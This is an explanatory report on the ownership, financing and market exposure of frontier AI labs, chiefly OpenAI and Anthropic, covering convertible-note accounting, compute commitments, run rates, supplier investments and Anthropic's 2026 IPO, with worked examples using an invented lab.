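# How frontier AI labs are owned and financed, and how exposed they are to market shocks

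## What is a frontier AI lab, and in what ways can one be funded?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. Examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models. They are called labs because they used to be mostly research groups, but today they also sell products.

Frontier AI labs spend heavily on training models and on running them for customers. In training, computers pass an enormous body of text, code and images through a network of numerical settings, repeatedly adjusting those settings to improve the network's predictions. A large training run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the lab pays for it before the model brings in any revenue. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to run once it is written, but an AI model has to compute every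 part of each answer afresh, so the lab's costs grow with use. The lab must also keep training new models because rivals release better ones.

"Compute" is the industry's word for the chips, data centres and electricity that all this consumes. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Staff are expensive too. Top researchers demand offers worth millions of dollars, as Christopher reported in *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future*.

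The expense is large, and its timing makes it dangerous. Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), so it has to guess how much its customers will want. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast early in 2026 that if a lab buys capacity for tenfold growth in a year and gets fivefold growth, "then you go bankrupt", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

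Frontier labs therefore need wealthy backers, and they differ mainly in who those backers are. OpenAI and Anthropic are stand-alone labs, which have no parent company. Outside investors, business partners and lenders cover the costs that revenue from customers does not. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group are parent-funded labs, which sit inside larger companies whose other business, mostly advertising, pays for them. A lab can change groups, as Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, did when it merged with his rocket company SpaceX in 2026 and stopped being a stand-alone lab.

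### Where the money comes from

This example uses an invented stand-alone lab, Larkfield, to show the arithmetic. Its founders hold 80 million shares. In its first year, Larkfield takes in $120 million from customers and raises another $200 million from outsiders: $100 million by selling new shares, $50 million by issuing convertible notes and $50 million by borrowing from a bank.

The $120 million from customers is Larkfield's best funding, because Larkfield owes nothing more once it has provided the service. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, while individuals can take a monthly subscription. If a lab fails, customers who have not paid in advance lose little beyond the trouble of switching. But customers can also switch easily while the lab is healthy. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic has warned investors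 that many of its largest clients have no long-term contract and could reduce or stop their spending.

Equity means ownership shares. Larkfield sells 20 million new shares at $5 each, and the buyers get a fifth of the company and of whatever it may be worth later. Larkfield never has to repay them. The founders' stake falls from 100 to 80 percent, which investors call dilution. Larkfield's valuation is now $500 million, the latest price of $5 multiplied by all 100 million shares, but the company received only the $100 million paid for the new ones.

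A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on terms set in advance. An investment fund lends Larkfield $50 million and may take 10 million shares, at $5 each, instead of repayment. If the share price rises to $15, the fund converts the loan and holds shares worth $150 million. If Larkfield struggles, the fund doesn't convert, and Larkfield has to repay the $50 million.

The bank lends Larkfield $50 million at 10 percent, collects $5 million a year in interest and expects the $50 million back on a fixed date. It earns nothing extra if Larkfield succeeds, so it has little reason to take risks and asks for a claim on Larkfield's chips as security. Stand-alone labs do borrow this way. Anthropic, for example, has a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks, Hindustan Times reported.

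Suppliers also invest in labs by buying shares or notes, but they have a further motive, which is to gain a customer. Suppose a cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, buys 8 million of Larkfield's 20 million new shares for $40 million. In the same year, Larkfield pays that company $100 million for compute. The cloud company now has a stake in the lab and a large customer, and its $40 million has come back as sales. An investor that is also the lab's supplier, customer or distributor is called a strategic investor, and an arrangement in which the investor's money returns to it as sales is called circular financing. Larkfield doesn't have to repay the $40 million, but it must pay for the compute, and under a take-or-pay contract it must pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

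A lab with a parent company doesn't need most of these financing arrangements. If a profitable search company owned all of Larkfield, it could cover the shortfall from its advertising income, and the lab would have no notes, bank or share price to worry about. In return, the parent would get everything the lab makes and the right to direct it. The parent would ordinarily expect no repayment. If the lab failed, the parent's shareholders would bear the loss, but the rest of the business would help absorb it.

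When a stand-alone lab fails, the law determines what happens to its investors' and creditors' money. In the United States, a bankrupt company can close, with a trustee selling its assets to pay its debts (Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code), or try to reorganise (Chapter 11), according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2015) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Secured creditors, who hold a claim on particular assets, are paid first, then unsecured creditors, such as suppliers and bondholders, and finally the owners, according to FindLaw, a legal-information site.

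Suppose that Larkfield closes owing $50 million each to the bank, the fund that holds its notes, and the cloud company, whose bills it hasn't paid. Its chips sell for $50 million and everything else for another $50 million. The bank takes the chip money and is repaid in full. The fund and the cloud company split the other $50 million, so each recovers half of what it is owed. The shareholders get nothing. The cloud company therefore loses $25 million as a supplier and $40 million as an owner, though any profit it made on its earlier sales offsets these losses. If the fund had converted its notes into shares earlier, it would have been last in line for repayment, with the other owners.

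Some companies sell preferred shares. Fox Business' *What Is Corporate Bankruptcy?* lists the holders of these shares after lenders but ahead of ordinary shareholders in the order of repayment. This priority helps them only if anything is left once the company has paid its debts.

### Revenue, losses and cash

News reports about the labs mix several measures of money that can differ by tens of billions of dollars. Revenue is what a company earns from customers over a period. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Larkfield's monthly revenue grows from $5 million in January to $15 million in December, so its revenue for the year is $120 million but its run rate in December is $180 million. Both figures are correct, but the run rate is implicitly a forecast, which comes true only if later months are on average at least as good as December. Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate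 surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* cautions that a run rate can overstate growth when extrapolated from a seasonally strong quarter.

The table shows Larkfield's losses. The income column follows the usual order of an income statement, from revenue through operating costs to the final result, as in *income statement building blocks*, a guide by SEC staff. The cash column covers money that enters or leaves Larkfield's accounts, except the $200 million it raised. Larkfield's share price has risen from $5 to $15 over the year. For simplicity, Larkfield pays no tax.

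| Larkfield's year, in $ millions | Income | Cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue from customers | +120 | +120 |
| Compute | −100 | −100 |
| Wages and other running costs | −40 | −40 |
| Staff pay in the form of promised shares | −20 | 0 |
| **Operating loss** | **−40** | |
| Interest to the bank | −5 | −5 |
| Rise in the value of the convertible notes | −100 | 0 |
| Deposit on next year's chips | 0 | −25 |
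| **Net loss / net cash outflow** | **−145** | **−50** |

Larkfield's operating loss of $40 million is what the business cost to run minus what customers paid. The net loss also includes everything else, including a $100 million loss on the fund's notes. At $15 a share, those notes are worth $150 million, up from $50 million at the start, and Larkfield must record the increase as a loss under accounting rules, even though no money has moved. The reported loss is therefore larger because investors value the company more highly than before.

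Cash spending is the money a company pays out, which for Larkfield is $170 million. It excludes the promised shares, which cost Larkfield no money, and includes the deposit, which will not count as an expense until the chips are in use. Larkfield received $120 million from customers, so its cash fell by $50 million. It had raised $200 million, so $150 million remains. Its runway, the time until that cash runs out, is three years at the same rate. A company can keep operating for a long time despite large reported losses, as long as it has the cash to pay its bills.

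Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show the same pattern on a much larger scale. Hindustan Times reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion and called it profitable. That was generous, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported an operating loss of $567 million for the next quarter. But Mowshowitz was right on the main point, because the $80.7 billion net loss was not money spent.

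### Legal forms, and who decides

A nonprofit may earn money, but it must use that money for its stated purpose and cannot pay out profits to the people who run it. It has no shareholders, so it cannot raise money by selling shares, which is a drawback for an organisation that needs billions of dollars. OpenAI's current structure is a compromise in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds shares and special rights in a business that can sell shares to others.

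A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors must consider all three, but the duty does not specify how much weight to give safety relative to profit.

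An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. In the United States, the company first files an S-1, a document with its accounts and a list of the risks. Only the sale of new shares brings the company money. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 when Anthropic listed in November 2026, and about 956 million of them were new. Roughly $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion therefore went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. After an IPO, investors trade the shares among themselves and the company gets none of the proceeds. The share price still matters to the company because it determines how much it could raise by selling more shares and what its employees' shares are worth.

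A company can separate ownership from control. In the simplest case, each share carries both a claim on the company's value and a vote, so Larkfield's founders, with 80 percent of the shares, win every ballot. But Larkfield could sell the cloud company shares without votes. It could give its founders one special share with more than half of all votes, which they would keep even after selling all their other shares. It could also let trustees who own no shares choose most of the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive.

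Anthropic separates voting power from financial stakes in three ways. Strategic partners are the main holders of a class of stock without ordinary voting rights. A company that the seven co-founders set up holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

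Such rules stop funders from outvoting the people in charge, but they cannot make anyone fund the lab next year. An investor with no votes can still decline to buy more shares, a bank can refuse to renew a loan, and a supplier can sell its chips to someone else. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and by June was still under pressure to show that it could generate the cash to justify its valuation, as Eadicicco and Duffy reported in *OpenAI files for IPO*. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", though some $79 billion of new money was on the way at the time.

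A parent company can also change its mind about funding a lab, and more quickly than a crowd of investors can. But Google DeepMind has to convince only one funder, which has profits from other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have to convince customers, shareholders, suppliers and lenders, many of whom read the same news and may pull back in the same week. This report therefore tests the claim that a lab that must keep persuading outsiders to pay is more exposed to market shocks than one with a rich parent.

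## How much money do OpenAI and Anthropic need, and what have shareholders put in?

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had about $130 billion in cash. In the quarter ending that month, Anthropic's revenue covered almost all of its operating costs, while OpenAI's covered less than half. Both companies have also signed compute commitments (promises to buy or lease computing capacity in future years) worth several times their cash.

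Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because it had to publish its accounts before listing its shares. It filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and amended it on November 2. The amendment added third-quarter results and filled in a table of contractual obligations that, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) pointed out, Anthropic had left blank. An auditor has to check the full-year accounts in a US prospectus, but the quarterly figures are usually unaudited. OpenAI has filed its paperwork only confidentially, so public information about its finances comes from documents journalists have seen, their unnamed sources and occasional company statements.

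| $ billions | Anthropic | Status | OpenAI | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, 2025 | 4.59 | Audited | 13.07 | Commentator's newsletter |
| Operating loss, 2025 | 8.1 | Audited | 20.92 | Commentator's newsletter |
| Net loss, 2025 | 41.9 | Audited | 60.4 | Commentator's newsletter |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | Unaudited | 10 | Investor documents seen by the press |
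| Operating loss, third quarter, including stock pay | 0.57 | Unaudited | About 13.5 | Investor documents and an unnamed source |
| Cash and short-term investments, September 30 | About 132 | Unaudited | More than 130 "on its balance sheet" | Company statement |
| Commitments, almost all for compute | 895.4, running to 2045 | Unaudited | About 750 by the end of the decade | Press report |
| Part due within 12 months | 69.8 | Unaudited | Not public | |
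| Run rate | Over 65 in July | Unnamed sources | About 50 at the end of November | Unnamed sources |

OpenAI's 2025 figures come from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, and deserve less trust than the rest of the table. The figures for OpenAI's cash and commitments come from a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times (2026) carried in December.

### Revenue and losses

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). It was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose by 47 percent from the second quarter after more than doubling from the first quarter to the second. The slowdown disappointed some investors when Anthropic gave them an early version of the third-quarter figure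 in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion* (2026).

Much of the growth comes from existing customers buying more. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which tracks changes in existing customers' spending, was about 900 percent in September, meaning those customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Most of them pay by use, so their spending can also shrink quickly. Anthropic might have to turn away some revenue, since it estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

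Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Customers wanted more than its booked capacity could supply, so it bought $5 billion of compute on short-term deals, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. The loss also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge linked to a donation-matching programme, Hindustan Times reported. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thought any profits could last only a quarter or two before Anthropic returned to losses.

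OpenAI's losses are much larger. Its revenue grew by about half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, but its operating loss still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Those losses exclude share-based pay, which an unnamed source put at $2.6 billion for the quarter, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*. Including it brings the quarter's loss to about $13.5 billion.

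With stock pay counted as a cost for both companies, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion and Anthropic lost $0.6 billion. Both also give investors an "adjusted" operating margin, which is the operating result as a percentage of revenue, excluding certain costs. OpenAI's was −109 percent in the third quarter. Anthropic's was 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg. The companies may exclude somewhat different costs, but no plausible difference in method would close a gap that large.

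Part of the explanation is probably that most people use ChatGPT for free. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for it, or 8.5 percent of weekly users. That means about eleven people use compute for free for every one who pays. OpenAI has started showing ads to free users, but that business had reached only $3 billion a year by December.

### OpenAI's two run rates

In late September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate was near $70 billion. In October the Financial Times reported from investor documents that the September figure was almost $50 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*. The run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. The two September figures came from different calculations, so the $20 billion difference between them was not business that OpenAI lost in the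 autumn.

Both companies calculate their run rates in roughly the same way. Anthropic multiplies the past 28 days' usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times a month's subscription fees. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. The main difference is that Anthropic counts sales of Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI leaves comparable sales out, according to the Financial Times. This matters because 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reported.

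One explanation for the higher figure is that OpenAI's revenue was recalculated using Anthropic's method. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that its $68 billion figure counted all the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* gives a different explanation. Investors had estimated OpenAI's run rate at $40 billion in August, then raised that estimate by about 70 percent after hearing that revenue had grown by that much. This calculation also gives $68 billion, which makes the second explanation plausible.

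The calculations below use the lower figure, $50 billion, because it fits better with OpenAI's results. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter averages $40 billion a year, and a fast-growing company could well end such a quarter at an annual pace of $50 billion. To end it at $70 billion, OpenAI would need about $20 billion a year in partnership sales that it doesn't count as its own.

Anthropic's revenue run rate was $47 billion in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026), and passed $65 billion in July. The calculations for Anthropic use $68 billion, which is four times the third-quarter revenue in its published accounts.

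### Can they pay next year's bills?

Anthropic's commitments for the 12 months from October 2026 come to $69.8 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay the whole amount and have about $62 billion left. Share sales in November brought in another $104.8 billion after fees, raising the $132 billion to about $237 billion, or 3.4 times the year's commitments.

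This sum leaves out customer payments, which were $17 billion in the third quarter alone. It also leaves out wages and any further compute that Anthropic has to buy at short notice. Employees' stock awards also require some cash, because Anthropic plans to use part of the IPO money to pay taxes on them.

Anthropic has so far spent little of the money it has raised. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion of it, according to extraETF's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz also concluded from similar figures that the company "has spent very little money". Most of its commitments are for later years. Anthropic expects about $447.5 billion of them to fall before the end of 2030. After the first year's $69.8 billion, that leaves an average of $116 billion a year. By comparison, it spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine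 months of 2026.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed flat at $68 billion a year, its money would run out in the autumn of 2030. In the third quarter, its operating costs other than compute and the donation charge ran at about $23 billion a year. With $70 billion of compute on top, it would be $25 billion short in the first year, and its $237 billion would fall to $212 billion. From October 2027 the shortfall would be about $71 billion a year. This is a rough estimate, because the bills won't arrive evenly and some of the $23 billion is stock pay. On these figures, Anthropic could survive several years of stagnation without raising more money, but not a collapse in sales.

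OpenAI hasn't published how much of its commitments falls due within a year, so the same calculation isn't possible. The closest substitute is to estimate how long its money would last at the current rate of spending. Excluding stock pay, its third-quarter operating loss amounts to about $44 billion a year, which $130 billion would cover for about three years. This assumes that OpenAI can spend everything it counts in the $130 billion and makes no large advance payments for chips or buildings.

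Three years is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI has promised to spend much more than it does now. If "the end of the decade" means the end of 2030, its $750 billion of commitments average about $176 billion a year. Its spending in the third quarter, excluding stock pay, ran at about $84 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and the commitments were spread evenly, OpenAI would be $126 billion short each year before paying its staff, and its money would last about one year. The payments probably start low and climb, so the money would last between one and three years. OpenAI can only meet these commitments if its revenue grows several times over or if investors and lenders supply much more money.

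### How large are the commitments next to revenue?

OpenAI's commitments through the end of 2030 are larger relative to its revenue than Anthropic's. OpenAI has committed $750 billion over that period, 15 times its annualised revenue, while Anthropic has committed less than 7 times its own. Anthropic's total commitments are $895.4 billion, about 13 times its annualised revenue, but half of that falls due after 2030, some of it as late as 2045. If OpenAI's annualised revenue had really been $70 billion, its ratio would be about 11.

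These ratios compare many years of bills with one year of revenue, so they don't mean that either company owes 13 or 15 times what it can pay. The labs will also use part of the compute to serve customers, which brings in revenue. A low ratio is therefore not always a good sign, since a lab that made no commitments would lack the compute to sell its services.

The $895.4 billion also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals that don't fix a dollar amount, as National Law Review noted. The total is also growing fast. The purchase commitments within it, which exclude leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later, and a later version of the prospectus put the total at $900.9 billion.

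How much of this a lab could cancel matters most in a bad year. The first public version of Anthropic's prospectus listed at least $518 billion of commitments. About 80 percent of that was under contracts that Anthropic cannot end or must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Under its contract with Amazon, for example, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on cloud services by April 2036, must pay any shortfall, and can leave only if Amazon seriously breaks the agreement. If the same 80 percent applied to the full $895.4 billion, Anthropic would be unable to avoid about $716 billion. Press reports on OpenAI's $750 billion don't separate binding commitments from those it could cancel, which is probably the largest gap in what outsiders know about its position.

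Anthropic's bill could also shrink if its partners can't raise the money to buy chips. It warned in its filing that it may then not get all the capacity it has contracted for. It would presumably pay less, but also have less to sell.

### Why did a rising valuation produce a $104 billion loss?

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but an operating loss of only $1.26 billion. Boran explained in *Anthropic's guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much* that $94.3 billion of the difference came from a change in the value of the company's convertible notes and similar instruments.

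Larkfield, the invented lab from the previous section, recorded a $100 million loss in its first year because its share price had risen and an investment fund could exchange its $50 million of Larkfield notes for 10 million shares. The table shows the value of those notes for two more years, simplified to equal what the 10 million shares would sell for.

| What happens | Share price | Value of the notes | What Larkfield records | Cash |
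| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fund lends the money | $5 | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million comes in |
| End of the first year | $15 | $150 million | $100 million loss | None |
| End of the second year | $30 | $300 million | $150 million loss | None |
| Prices slump in the third year | $20 | $200 million | $100 million gain | None |
| The fund takes its shares | $20 | The notes no longer exist | Nothing | None |

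Larkfield counts the notes among its debts, and that debt grows as the 10 million promised shares gain value. When the fund takes its shares, Larkfield issues them and the debt disappears. Over the three years, Larkfield has recorded losses of $150 million after subtracting the gain, and has paid out nothing.

The other owners do bear a cost, though. The fund received shares worth $200 million for the $50 million it lent, and the $150 million difference came from the other owners, whose percentage of the company shrank. Boran fairly calls the resulting figure "almost useless" as a guide to how the business is doing, but it is a reasonable measure of what the early lenders gained at the other owners' expense.

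The third year in the table is the most relevant to a market shock. Larkfield's shares have lost a third of their value and new funding has become harder to find, yet the fall in the share price improves its reported result by $100 million. At a lab with many convertible notes, cash and operating results, not the net loss, are therefore the figures to check for early signs of trouble.

Anthropic's accounts show the same effect. In May 2026 it sold shares at a valuation of $965 billion, about five times its $183 billion valuation in September 2025. In the quarter that included the sale, it made an operating profit of $974 million but a net loss of $66.3 billion. Revaluing the notes had already cost it $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The investors booked gains as Anthropic's valuation rose. Amazon, for example, reported a $9.5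 billion pretax gain on its Anthropic investment in the third quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. OpenAI's 2025 accounts show a similar gap of about $40 billion between operating loss and net loss, which capefearadvisors attributes to the same kind of revaluation.

Boran expected these losses to end once the notes turned into shares, but some of Amazon's notes remain. Amazon kept a cap on its stake, so it owned 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the IPO rather than the 23.8 percent it would own if it converted everything, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The remaining notes convert into about 1.6 billion shares. If Anthropic keeps accounting for them the same way, each $1 rise in its share price will add about $1.6 billion to its reported loss.

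### What have shareholders put in?

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at $965 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If both valuations include the new money, OpenAI's new shareholders got about 14 percent of the company and Anthropic's got just under 7 percent. A high valuation lets a lab raise more money while giving up less of the company. If investors had valued Anthropic at half as much in May, it would have had to give up twice the share for the same $65 billion.

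Most of Anthropic's private investors were professional funds that manage other people's savings. The investment firm ICONIQ led Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025 with Fidelity and Lightspeed, according to Stocktwits' *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). The state investment funds of Singapore and Qatar and a pension fund for Ontario teachers also took part. Seven firms, including the venture capital firm Sequoia and the asset manager Capital Group, jointly led the May 2026 round, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cited TechCrunch.

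The largest single shareholders are technology companies. After Anthropic's listing, Google held 13.7 percent of the company, slightly less than Amazon. Microsoft had a 27 percent stake in OpenAI in late 2025, after backing it with $13.75 billion. All three also sell compute to the labs they own shares in.

Anthropic went public in November 2026. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but strong demand let it and its co-sellers sell 980 million at $83, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, nearly all of it for Anthropic, and was the largest IPO on record, ahead of the roughly $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Investors bought despite growing talk of an AI bubble and volatile technology stocks.

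Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and TSMC's investment arm $500 million, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Every buyer sells chips or computing capacity that Anthropic needs. Google's and AMD's purchases, almost half of the total, counted towards investments they had already promised, so the placement brought Anthropic less than $26 billion in new support.

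Reports valued Anthropic at either $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion at the IPO price. The lower figure counts only the roughly 13 billion shares that existed. The higher, "fully diluted" figure also counts shares Anthropic may still have to issue, such as those under staff options. The larger share count is better for estimating what fraction of future profits each share will bring.

Anthropic has raised close to $246 billion from investors since its founding in 2021, counting the $141.1 billion raised by June and the two November sales. Some of that came as convertible notes rather than direct share sales. OpenAI has also raised money since March, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in a smaller round than it first sought.

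### How do founders and staff sell their shares?

Both labs pay their employees partly in shares, which are little help with living expenses until they can be sold. While a company is private, employees can sell only when it allows them to, usually to investors who want a larger stake. Some Anthropic employees did this before the IPO, according to AskHoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. OpenAI was in early talks in August 2025 about a similar sale by current and former employees. The lab gets no money from such a sale, but its employees have less reason to leave for a rival that pays in cash.

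Anthropic's founders appear to be the only shareholders who sold in the IPO itself. Each of the seven planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, and their total of 23,648,646 matches the number of existing shares in the offering. At $83 a share, each founder received about $280 million before fees.

Existing shareholders in an IPO normally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, so that their shares don't all reach the market at once. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days from the date of the prospectus or until the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027, with about 23 dates or events on which some shares may be released early.

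Anthropic had 1.77 billion stock options outstanding before the IPO, each giving its holder, usually an employee, the right to buy a share at a price set earlier. At $83 a share, the shares under those options would be worth $147 billion, nearly twice what the IPO raised, before subtracting what the holders must pay for them. If Anthropic needs to sell more shares in 2027, it may have to find buyers while many of its employees are selling too.

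## Why do cloud and chip companies invest in the labs that buy from them?

Cloud and chip companies invest in AI labs mainly because it brings them a very large customer. They also get shares that may rise in value and, in some cases, a model to sell to their own customers. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, and having a leading lab train on those chips helps advertise them. The labs get money and access to scarce data-centre capacity.

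The table shows the main deals for which the lab's side of the bargain is public.

| Partner and lab | Money for the lab | What the lab agreed to buy | Partner's stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $13.75 billion | An extra $250 billion of cloud services | 24% in September 2026 |
| Amazon, OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | $138 billion of cloud services | Not public |
| Amazon, Anthropic | $18 billion paid, up to $15 billion more | At least $110 billion of cloud services by April 2036 | 14.7% after the IPO |
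| Google, Anthropic | About $33 billion paid, up to $10 billion more | At least $121.3 billion of cloud services by 2033 | 13.7% after the IPO |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, then $1 billion at the IPO | At least $44.9 billion of cloud services by 2033 | Not public |
| Nvidia, Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, then $10 billion at the IPO | Up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems | Not public |
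| Broadcom, Anthropic | Up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, then $1 billion at the IPO | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Not public |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). For several years Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier, and it could build OpenAI's models into its own products. OpenAI has since regained much of its freedom by promising to spend more.

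In October 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure as a public benefit corporation. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would hold about 27 percent of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, and keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new compute orders before any other supplier could.

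Some of Microsoft's rights still depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. For example, OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft would end once an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI. Each company therefore had a large financial interest in whether OpenAI had built AGI, even though the term is vague.

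A second agreement, in April 2026, removed that condition. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company. Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that also added $100 billion to OpenAI's existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. That deal gave OpenAI a pressing reason to want the new terms with Microsoft.

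Microsoft has already received at least as much revenue from OpenAI as it invested in the company. It booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and another $10 billion in the following quarter, almost 11 percent of its total revenue for that quarter, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the figure. If it is right, about $2 billion of the $10 billion was revenue share and the rest was mostly payment for cloud services.

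### Amazon and Google with Anthropic

In its first deal with Anthropic, in 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Amazon and its customers received preferred access to Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic agreed to run its AI mainly on AWS and to buy thousands of Amazon's chips, according to Salzburger Nachrichten's *Amazon pumpt Milliarden in KI-Entwickler Anthropic*.

Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, according to its own accounts as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in blocks of $5 billion that depend on how much computing capacity is in place. Amazon therefore invests more as Anthropic uses more of its data centres.

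Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic by October and committed another $20 billion tied to performance targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Google used half of that $20 billion to buy shares in the November placement. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts let Google tie its funding to Anthropic's revenue, but Anthropic blacked out the targets.

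These conditions could make a bad year worse, because a lab that misses its targets loses funding just when its sales are weak. The danger to Anthropic is small at present, because Amazon and Google have only about $25 billion of conditional money left to pay, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic held after its IPO.

Anthropic has committed to spend much more with Google, Amazon and Microsoft than they have invested in it. Its minimum commitments total $276.2 billion, which it owes whether or not it uses the computing capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays as the companies deliver the capacity, so they receive little of this money until their data centres are ready.

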